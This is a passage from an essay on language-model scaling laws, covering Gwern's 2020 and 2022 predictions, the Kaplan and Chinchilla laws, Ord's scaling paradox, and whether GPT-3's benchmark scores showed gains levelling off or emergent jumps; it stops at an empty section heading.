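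So the argument about budgets is sound, but it concerns how fast models can grow and leaves open whether a larger model would be better. Budgets also allow for one or two more very large jumps, which might be enough to matter a great deal. Jones drew the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. He used "overhang" to mean a period when people can already build far more powerful AI but haven't realized it, and he worried that GPT-3 would set off projects 100 times larger within months.

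That didn't happen. In late October 2020, Gwern noted that nobody had yet announced a comparable model even as large as Turing-NLG, which had a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. Nine months after publishing his post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and wished he had made more concrete predictions. He still believed the money was available, but persuading the people who controlled it had been much harder than he expected. The supply of chips was also a limit. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers, so a single project 100 times larger would have needed a whole quarter's supply.

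### How the 2022 predictions turned out

On GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that "the curves have not bent" and made predictions for the next two years. He later added notes on how some of them had turned out.

| Prediction in May 2022 | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong |
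| The largest vision models will resist adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool them) without special techniques | Not yet proven; researchers abandoned the question |
| Models will be able to keep learning after their initial training, as a natural result of scale | Supported by research, but not used in practice |
| Simpler networks may replace attention, the transformer's central operation | Still plausible, but inferior and not used in practice |
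| Neural networks will displace older methods for data in tables | Largely true |
| Somebody will get around to generating music | True: Suno and Udio did |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for many kinds of task, may or may not generalize remarkably | Unknown; Google redirected the effort to competing with ChatGPT |

Gwern calls the first of these his "most important wrong prediction". OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its popularity frightened the large companies into releasing their own. He doesn't feel bad about missing this, since he thinks nobody inside or outside OpenAI could have predicted it.

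Several of his predictions have no verdict. He was right that AI would next become able to generate video. He expected no major progress in self-driving cars, but by 2024 Waymo was selling driverless taxi rides in several American cities. He also thought China was probably overrated, but Chinese companies later released some of the best downloadable models.

Most of these predictions are about companies and products, so they provide little evidence for or against the scaling hypothesis. The two about adversarial examples and continued learning are a better test, because Gwern expected size to provide what researchers had been trying to achieve with special techniques. By his own account, neither has yet happened in practice. He also gave no probabilities and hardly any numbers, a fault he had complained about in the critics, so the list is hard to score.

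## Do scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns?

Scaling laws do predict diminishing returns, in the ordinary sense of the phrase. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or its training compute. In every such law for language models, each further unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, who worked out the best-known laws, noted this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), four months before OpenAI presented GPT-3. Because their laws are power laws, they wrote, "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale".

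Yet Gwern wrote of GPT-3 that the increase in size "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". The two statements are compatible, because people use "diminishing returns" and "limit" for at least three different things:

- Smaller gains per unit of compute. The loss keeps falling just as the formula predicts, but each step costs more than the last.
- A departure from the scaling law. The loss comes out higher than the formula predicts.
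- A floor. Some of the loss can never go away, because text is partly unpredictable. If a story reports a fair coin toss, no model can do better than even odds on "heads", which is a loss of 0.69 on that word. Researchers call this part the irreducible loss.

Gwern meant that there was no departure from the known power laws. In a one-line note on his website, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, he explains that returns have always diminished, and that people who use the phrase really mean results worse than those laws predict. That usage makes sense for researchers, but whoever pays for the computers has reason to care about the ordinary meaning too.

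### The curve for GPT-3

The curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to the losses of their models is

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Extending the curve gives the following:

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,640 | 1.73 | |
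| 10 | 36,400 | 1.55 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 364,000 | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.64 million | 1.24 | 0.15 |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%, since 10^(−0.048) is about 0.9. The falls in the last column shrink only slowly, which makes the returns look better than they are, because each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above. At ten times GPT-3's compute, one extra petaflop/s-day lowers the loss by about an eleventh as much as it would at GPT-3's level. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.048) times the compute, or nearly two million times.

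These diminishing returns do not mean that the curve is "bending". A power law is a straight line when both axes of the chart are logarithmic, meaning that each step along an axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. The exponent, here −0.048, is the slope of the line. The curve would bend if a large model's loss were well above the line, but Brown and colleagues saw "only small deviations" as their models extended the trend by another factor of 100 in compute. The compute law that Kaplan and colleagues had already published gives a loss of about 1.76 for a model with GPT-3's compute, very close to 1.73, though the two teams used different mixtures of text.

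### Did GPT-3 halve GPT-2's loss?

Gwern's essay reports a much larger improvement, apparently because of a mistake about units. It gives GPT-2 a loss of about 3.3 and GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss.

The GPT-2 and GPT-3 figures are in different units. Gwern got the GPT-2 figure by taking the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, which gives 3.32 bits. The GPT-3 figure comes from the formula above, which gives the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so GPT-2's loss is 2.30 nats (ln 10). As a check, Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size, which also uses nats, gives 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2.

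From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.30 to 1.73. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different collections of text. GPT-3 used roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-2, and on the fitted curve alone, that increase would lower the loss by about 20%.

The correction does only limited damage to Gwern's argument. He asked what a further fall of about 30% in the loss would bring, given that a 50% fall had brought so much. In the right units, a fall of only 25% had brought all the improvements he admired, and the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by slightly more than that. The mistake exaggerated the past fall, which made the next one look small by comparison. The next fall would still require ten times as large an increase in compute as the last one.

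### A contradiction in the first scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the network's shape had little effect on loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. Loss depended strongly on model size, data and compute, following a separate power law for each.

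| What holds the model back | Loss | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 5% lower |
| Tokens of text, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 6% lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 3% lower |

Each formula applies only when the other factors don't limit performance. If a developer keeps enlarging the model but not the dataset, the gains shrink much faster than the law for parameters predicts.

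The compute law also holds only if the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go into a larger model. With ten times the compute, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. They wrote that "Big models may be more important than big data", and OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, which had very many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on.

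But this advice led to a contradiction, which Kaplan and colleagues pointed out themselves. For a training run of a million petaflop/s-days, about 275 times GPT-3's, the compute law predicts a loss of about 1.33. Under the recommended division, that run would use only about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the data law predicts that a model of any size trained on that much text can't get below about 1.41.

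Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing point near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected their laws to break down at or before that point. They also conjectured that it might be where transformers have learned all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would be a rough estimate of the lowest possible loss.

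In January 2020, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" conjectured a point at which Transformer language models reach their maximum performance, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3 then used more than a third of the compute estimated for that point and reached a loss of about 1.73. Anyone who took the conjecture at face value therefore had good reason, from OpenAI's own research, to expect that GPT-3 was close to the limit. This is a better argument for a limit than most of what critics wrote that year.

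### Chinchilla

The contradiction turned out to come from the advice about dividing compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find out how a developer should spend a fixed amount of compute (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). In the simplest of their three methods, they chose nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes, training the smaller models on more text. For every budget, an intermediate size gave the lowest loss, because smaller models couldn't represent enough and larger ones had seen too little text.

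As the compute budget grew, the best model size and the best number of training tokens rose at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about three times the parameters and train on about three times the text.

To test this, DeepMind compared two models trained with the same amount of compute. Its existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored higher on almost every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On 62 tasks from a benchmark called BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1%, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. DeepMind also switched to a slightly better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training,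 so the changes in model size and data may not explain the whole improvement.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their experiments in one formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the irreducible loss for the text they used. The middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for having too little text. The contradiction in the earlier laws can't arise here because the parameter penalty is always above zero, so no model can do better than the limit set by the amount of text it has seen.

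Putting the sizes of four well-known models into the formula shows what had gone wrong:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

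(GPT-3's loss is 2.00 here and 1.73 above because the formula is for DeepMind's text, and losses on different text aren't comparable.)

GPT-3's limited training text added four times as much to its loss as its limited number of parameters did. With infinitely many parameters and the same 300 billion tokens, its loss would have been 1.94, which Chinchilla reached with 70 billion parameters and more text.

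### What happened to "bigger is better"

The correction badly weakened the idea that the number of parameters was what mattered. By Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on about four trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI used. With OpenAI's compute, the best choice would have been a model of roughly 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Much of the public excitement about GPT-3 had been about its 175 billion parameters, more than two-thirds of which were a poor use of that compute.

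It also shows how easily people could have mistaken a bad training recipe for a limit of scaling. Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, had three times as many parameters as GPT-3. It beat GPT-3 by only one to three points on three common-sense tests, although it did much better on a set of yes-or-no questions. Someone looking at those three results in early 2022 could reasonably have concluded that further scaling would bring little improvement. According to the formula, tripling the parameters had lowered the loss by about 0.01, because the builders had not also increased the training text.

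The result supported the broader claim about scale, which covers data and compute as well as model size. Chinchilla had no new architecture and took no more compute to train than Gopher, yet it performed much better. GPT-3's curve reflected one way of dividing compute between model size and data, and a different division gave lower loss. But further progress would need far more text, and there might not be enough.

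Hoffmann and colleagues think Kaplan and colleagues got the balance between model size and training text wrong because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally reduce it gradually over a run, and a model performs best only when the reduction ends at about the same time as training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model regardless of how much text it saw, so models stopped early looked worse than they should have.

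Later work points to other causes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues studying small models without counting their embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary. This table holds less than half a percent of GPT-3's parameters, but one of the smallest models in the 2020 experiments had 6.4 million parameters in its table and only about 400,000 that were counted. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduces the gap, then closes it by changing how training begins and by adjusting the learning rate and batch size (the amount of text processed before each change to the parameters) to suit each model. These changes lowered the loss considerably for small models and hardly at all for large ones, so the small models had been performing worse than they could, which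 changed the slope of the line.

### How far to trust a fitted curve

In June 2026, the AI researcher Lilian Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* called scaling laws one of the field's most critical empirical findings and described them as "about how to allocate precious compute optimally" between parameters and data. This is a more modest role than Gwern gave them in 2020, and the history of the laws supports the more modest view. In a comment on Nardo's *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022), jacob_cannell wrote that the main effect of Chinchilla should be to "undermine confidence in the generality and utility" of the laws.

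Small differences between fitted curves become large when the curves are extrapolated. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got similar exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. But for a model with 175 billion parameters, the three methods give optimal training sets of 3.7 trillion, 4.3 trillion and 12 trillion tokens respectively. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the estimates range from 216 trillion to more than 1,400 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in results they had fitted with a straight line, which would mean that the best large models are smaller than they predicted. They had only two large training runs to check their predictions against.

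Their formula is also limited to models trained on plenty of text, most of it only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that the formula gives absurd results when text is scarce. With a single token of training text, it gives a loss above 400, while a model that assigned equal probability to every token in GPT-3's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. The formula also can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text, and it treats a repeated page as new.

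*(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* surveyed more than 50 papers and found that most leave out details that other researchers would need to reproduce their scaling laws. It also found that the choice of equation, training setup or fitting method can change the conclusion.

A scaling law with a known cause would be safer to extrapolate than one that is only a line fitted to data. One proposed explanation, in Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference between representations, which occurs because a model has to represent many more features of language than it has dimensions. In this account, the interference halves when the network's width doubles. But *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes it as unclear why the loss follows a power law.

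The estimate of the floor is especially shaky because nobody has observed a model there, and the figure of 1.69 is extrapolated from models well above it. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a post written two months after the Chinchilla paper, plots the old and new laws together as functions of compute. They are similar over the range that researchers had tested, but the old law falls to zero and the new one levels off at 1.69. Zero must be wrong, because text isn't perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues had already acknowledged that their lines would eventually have to level off, but nobody could tell where from the data available in 2020.

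### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the strongest criticism of scaling laws while accepting that they are accurate. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he argues that people admired the charts without looking at the numbers on the axes. In the best-known chart from Kaplan and colleagues, a line runs from the top left to the bottom right. Along that line, the loss halves from 6 to 3 while the compute rises by a factor of a million. Any power law would look the same if the software cropped the axes to fit, so the steepness of the line on the page doesn't show how quickly loss falls as compute increases.

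Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Since the loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy. The data needed rises as the 11th power, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists usually worry about a method when the resources it needs rise faster than the third power. Ord adds that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each differed noticeably from the model before, but that each also used about 70 times as much compute, and that people in most fields would expect at least a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

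Ord's arithmetic is right, and it shows that a straight line does not mean steady returns. But the 20th power depends heavily on how he defines accuracy. He counts the whole loss as inaccuracy, including the part that comes from coin tosses and other things nobody could predict. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that how far the loss is above this unavoidable part would be a more meaningful measure, and it gives a very different result.

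By the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute, split well between model size and training data, removes about 30% of the loss above the floor that scaling can't lower. Starting from Chinchilla's level, this reduces the total loss by only about 4%, because the floor makes up most of it. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the compute, while halving the total loss on GPT-3's curve takes nearly two million times. A 70-fold increase in compute, as between GPT models, would bring a model almost halfway to the floor from any starting point.

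Ord thinks Chinchilla strengthens his case because its curve flattens even on logarithmic axes. By his measure he is right, since no amount of compute could raise "accuracy" above 1/1.69, or about 0.59. But this limit comes from the text more than from the method, as even a perfect predictor would score 0.59. This reply relies on an uncertain estimate of the floor, though, and each halving of the loss above the floor still takes 90 times the compute. Progress requires large increases in compute by any of these measures, but only Ord's makes it look hopeless.

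He thinks the laws show "poor but predictable scaling", but that it still made sense for companies to pursue it because they could afford to spend thousands of times more than anyone had yet spent, and because the prize, possibly the automation of a large part of human work, was so valuable. Revenue might also rise much faster than technical measures of quality. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, points out that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of work, so the resources needed also depend on how efficiently hardware and software do that work. This efficiency can improve while the exponent stays the same.

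### Small falls in loss, large gains in ability

Ord's paradox matters less if a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability. Gwern argued in 2020 that it can, and that "the last bits are deepest". A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4, although the output is still gibberish. After that, the improvements get smaller and more interesting. Suppose one model guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" and another always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, but pronouns like this are so rare that getting them right lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors such as treating a dead person in a story as alive affect the average far less.

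Kaplan and colleagues had similarly suggested that a smooth fall in loss might hide changes in what a model can do, just as smooth growth in an economy doesn't show which inventions are behind it.

The argument shows that a small fall in loss could reflect a large gain in ability, but a model could also achieve the same fall by memorizing more song lyrics and addresses. It might use all its extra capacity on surface details and never learn to reason. Gwern admitted that, for roughly this reason, the argument had felt to him like a magic trick before GPT-3.

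Chinchilla and Gopher shared an architecture and a training budget, so comparing them gives some evidence that a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain on benchmarks. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference in loss of 0.08, or about 4%. Part of that difference may come from Chinchilla having seen more of the test text during training. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU and nearly 11 points higher on reading-comprehension questions from school exams. A reader's comment on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* also cited experiments on other kinds of data, in which classification after fine-tuning kept improving even as the models' loss approached its floor.

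The gains were uneven, though. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also did worse on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and judging logical arguments. These are small tests and some of the differences may be noise, but they fit poorly with Gwern's argument, since he expected a model to need logic, among other things, to predict the last and hardest parts of text.

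## Did GPT-3's test scores show gains levelling off?

GPT-3's scores levelled off on some tests and rose faster than ever on others, and several tests were too small to show either pattern clearly. Its loss had stayed close to the fitted curve, but loss is an average over all kinds of text, and one skill can stall while the average improves. People who wanted to know whether scaling was still bringing gains therefore looked at the scores task by task.

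Brown and colleagues published scores for every task and all eight model sizes in Appendix H of their paper. In the discussion under his post, nostalgebraist called the graphs there the clearest evidence on whether few-shot prompting would keep improving with size, and he found them discouraging. On many tasks, including WiC, MultiRC, ANLI and most of the reading-comprehension tests, he saw a curve that was "mostly flat by the 175B point" and seemed unlikely to close the gap with fine-tuned systems. The results for BoolQ, CB and WSC looked so noisy to him that the gains from size could be large or close to zero. He found the trend more encouraging for translation and a few other tasks.

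The commenter dxu saw sudden jumps in several of the same graphs and compared them to phase changes in physics. In dxu's reading, scores on BoolQ and CB hardly moved among the middle-sized models, then rose sharply at 175 billion parameters. Dxu also asked how nostalgebraist could tell whether a curve was flat because the architecture was unsuited to the task or because the model was not yet large enough.

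Nostalgebraist first thought this seemed "fair and important", but after looking at the graphs again he decided that the jumps were "obviously not distinguishable from noise". The two of them didn't discuss it further, but the published scores are enough to estimate the noise.

### The scores

The table gives few-shot scores, as percentages, for seven of the disputed tasks. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. In ANLI and CB, it decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, and WSC tests whether the model can tell what a pronoun refers to. MultiRC questions can have several correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it judges every option correctly.

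| Parameters | WiC | MultiRC | ANLI, round 3 | BoolQ | CB | WSC | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 49.8 | 6.1 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 58.7 | 0.2 |
| 350M | 55.0 | 11.8 | 34.4 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 60.6 | 0.5 |
| 760M | 53.0 | 16.8 | 35.1 | 62.0 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 0.3 |
| 1.3B | 53.0 | 20.8 | 36.0 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 0.6 |
| 2.7B | 51.6 | 24.7 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 0.8 |
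| 6.7B | 53.1 | 23.8 | 33.9 | 70.0 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 0.9 |
| 13B | 51.1 | 25.0 | 34.5 | 70.2 | 66.1 | 75.0 | 8.4 |
| 175B | 55.3 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 77.5 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 80.4 |
| Best fine-tuned system | 76.1 | 62.3 | 48.3 | 91.0 | 96.9 | 93.8 | – |

The raw gain from the last step can mislead, because going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters is a thirteenfold increase, far larger than any of the others. BoolQ scores rose by 7.3 points over that step, or about 6.5 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with about 6 between 350 million and 13 billion parameters. Scores stalled for a while before returning to their earlier trend, so BoolQ shows no sign of a phase change or of levelling off.

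Nostalgebraist's list of flat curves is weak evidence that gains were levelling off. MultiRC scores stalled between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, but then rose 7.5 points. Scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose from 55.2% to 60.8% to 65.4% over the last two increases in model size. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, GPT-3 scored 82.8%, above the best fine-tuned system's 79.4%, although overlap with the training text makes that result doubtful. Scores on ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank test on news articles, were flat, at 88.9% and then 89.0%, but the best fine-tuned system scored only 92.5%, so there was little room to improve.

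### Which jumps stand out from the noise?

A test is a sample of possible questions, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. It equals the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the model's true accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. CB has only 56 questions in the version used here, and WSC has 104. GPT-3 scored 82.1% on CB (46 out of 56), with a standard error of about 5 points. The next-largest model scored 66.1% (37 out of 56), with a standard error of about 6 points.

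The error in the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which is 8.1 points for CB. The table gives this error for the last step in model size on each task, from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. It also includes RTE, another test of whether one sentence implies another.

| Task | Questions | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by error |
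|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 104 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| WiC | 638 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| CB | 56 | 16.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| RTE | 277 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 1,500 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 7.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Three-digit addition | 2,000 | 72.0 | 1.1 | over 60 |

Chance alone produces an upward gap of two standard errors about once in 40 comparisons. The paper has roughly 40 such curves, and dxu picked out CB because it looked like a jump, so CB is weak evidence. Nostalgebraist was right about CB. Dxu described WSC as improving regularly from 2.6 billion parameters onwards, but its last two few-shot scores are identical. The rise from 58.7% for the smallest model to 75% is probably real (about 2.5 standard errors), but we can learn very little from the path between those scores.

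The gains on RTE, ANLI and BoolQ are too large to dismiss as sampling noise, and the gain on addition is far too large. ANLI needs some caution, because Brown and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on each of its three rounds of questions, and only one of the nine resulting curves shows a clear jump. They saw only "signs of life" there, although the score covered almost half the distance from guessing to the best fine-tuned system.

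These calculations treat the two models' errors as independent. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes a comparison more precise than such calculations suggest. But the calculations also leave out other sources of noise. For most of these tests, the researchers drew new examples for each prompt, but for WSC and MultiRC they used a single random set throughout, so an unlucky set could have affected every answer. Scores also depend on the choice of prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho point out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that earlier few-shot work used many held-out examples to tune things such as prompt wording, which makes a model look better at learning from a handful of examples than it is.

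### A flat curve that depended on the prompt

The best evidence for levelling off comes from RACE, a test that dxu didn't mention. It consists of reading-comprehension questions from English exams for Chinese school students. On the middle-school questions, the 13-billion-parameter model and GPT-3 both scored 58.1%. On the high-school questions, they scored 45.1% and 46.8% respectively, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90%. Over the whole range of sizes, the high-school score rose by about 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, reaching 90% would take nearly 11 more tenfold increases, which would be unaffordable.

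DeepMind's Gopher later scored 71.6% on the same high-school questions, even though the Chinchilla formula gives it almost the same loss as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues list the two scores side by side but warn that they aren't comparable, because OpenAI used a different question format. Some of the 25-point difference may come from the training text, but the format probably explains most of it. If so, GPT-3's curve was flat because of how OpenAI asked the questions, and extrapolating it would have been badly misleading.

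BoolQ shows the same problem within the GPT-3 paper. The last increase in model size raised the score by 7.3 points when the prompt included examples, but lowered it from 66.2% to 60.5% when the prompt had only an instruction (zero-shot), a drop of nearly five standard errors. Anyone looking only at the zero-shot curve would have concluded that scaling had started to lower performance.

This supports nostalgebraist's repeated point that few-shot scores are a poor measure of what a model knows. It also weakens the argument he based on those scores, that the gains were running out.

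### The test case: WiC

WiC was the clearest failure. GPT-3 scored 55.3% on the development set, which the researchers could use while choosing their prompts, but 49.4% on the separate test set, no better than guessing. A model with 350 million parameters scored 55.0% on the development set, so GPT-3's small margin above chance there did not come from its size. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the prompt, and none worked well.

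"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggests that the model's architecture might hurt it on tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as WiC and ANLI. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so it can't take the second text into account while it processes the first. The paper proposes building a bidirectional model of the same size. There was some reason to suspect the architecture, since BERT-Large, a bidirectional model several hundred times smaller than GPT-3, scored 69.6% on WiC after fine-tuning.

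In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) followed up the case by comparing one-shot scores across several families of models. Chinchilla also scored no better than chance. Google's PaLM, another left-to-right model, scored clearly above chance, but only in its largest version, which had 540 billion parameters and used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations of training compute, eight times as much as GPT-3. PaLM did not include the major architectural changes that OpenAI had suggested.

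So dxu's second explanation was at least partly right for this task. A left-to-right model could do it, and the flat curve was not a permanent limit. But PaLM still scored well below the best fine-tuned system, and one result above chance can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly or gradually between the two largest PaLM models. The result also doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about bidirectional models, which might have reached the same score with much less compute.

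It isn't clear that GPT-3 lacked the ability. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC just by writing better prompts. That would put GPT-3 at around 63%, though the comment is only a brief report with a link.

Part of the difficulty lies in WiC itself, which never specifies how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) give the example of "club", which can mean a sports club or a decision-making body. The official answer treats these as the same meaning (an organized group), so a model that distinguishes them loses the point. The team, which includes both of WiC's creators, built a new set of 1,185 sentence pairs in the same style because models might have memorized the original. On the new set, Meta's Llama 3 scored 75.1% with 70 billion parameters and 59.1% with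 8 billion. When the prompt listed the possible meanings, the scores rose to 80.4% and 64.1%.

Zhou and colleagues then checked 140 of the models' apparent errors by hand. Human judges agreed with the model in 76 of them, and the model had misunderstood the word in only 19. Scores on a test like this will level off well below 100% however good the models become, because of disagreements about the answer key.

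The Llama result also shows that a model doesn't need more parameters than GPT-3 to do better on WiC. The larger Llama has less than half as many, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, and then trained it further to follow instructions. Nobody has separated the effects of the extra text and the instruction training on WiC scores.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

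Wei and colleagues give WiC as one of about two dozen examples of *emergent* abilities, meaning ones that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Scores stay close to guessing until models reach some size, and then climb. Three-digit addition appears in the GPT-3 family at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. On the MMLU exam questions, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer do no better than guessing.

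If abilities arrive like this, a flat curve is poor evidence of a limit, but it is no evidence of a coming jump either. Any failure can be excused by saying that the ability might still emerge. When Wei and colleagues wrote, even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance on dozens of tasks in the BIG-bench collection. They expressed a hope, rather than a forecast, by calling these tasks prime candidates for future emergence.

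Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly mostly because of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer has five tokens and a model gets credit only if all five are right. If its accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady gains in accuracy produce accelerating gains in the score. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench occurred under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the correct option gets the highest probability. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked smooth.

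GPT-3's published addition scores allow a rough check. Assume that each answer has three digits and that errors on them are independent, which is only approximately true. The accuracy per digit is then the cube root of the score:

| Parameters | Score on three-digit addition | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15% | 11% |
| 1.3B | 0.55% | 18% |
| 6.7B | 0.9% | 21% |
| 13B | 8.4% | 44% |
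| 175B | 80.4% | 93% |

The scoring rule hid real progress in the smaller models. Their accuracy per digit rose from about 10%, which is what random digits would score, to about 20% over a 50-fold increase in size, while their totals stayed below 1%. But accuracy per digit then rose by another 23 points when the size doubled. On these assumptions, the scoring rule explains some of the jump but leaves a good deal unexplained.

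Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection and measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, and they accepted that the usual scores can hide gradual gains. However, they pointed out that many jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers to get partly right, and that knowing the loss still didn't let them predict when the score would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model can give the correct option steadily more probability without scoring any higher until that option becomes the most probable.

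The best answer to whether such thresholds are real comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text. On some tasks, all of the models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even on smoother measures. So some thresholds seem to be real, and they depend more on the loss than on the number of parameters.

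The dispute has limited bearing on whether gains were levelling off, since both sides agree that a score stuck near zero can hide improvement. The jump in the exact score also matters to anyone who needs correct sums, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly, because 44% accuracy per digit is useless to them and 93% is nearly useful.

### An attempt to extrapolate the curves

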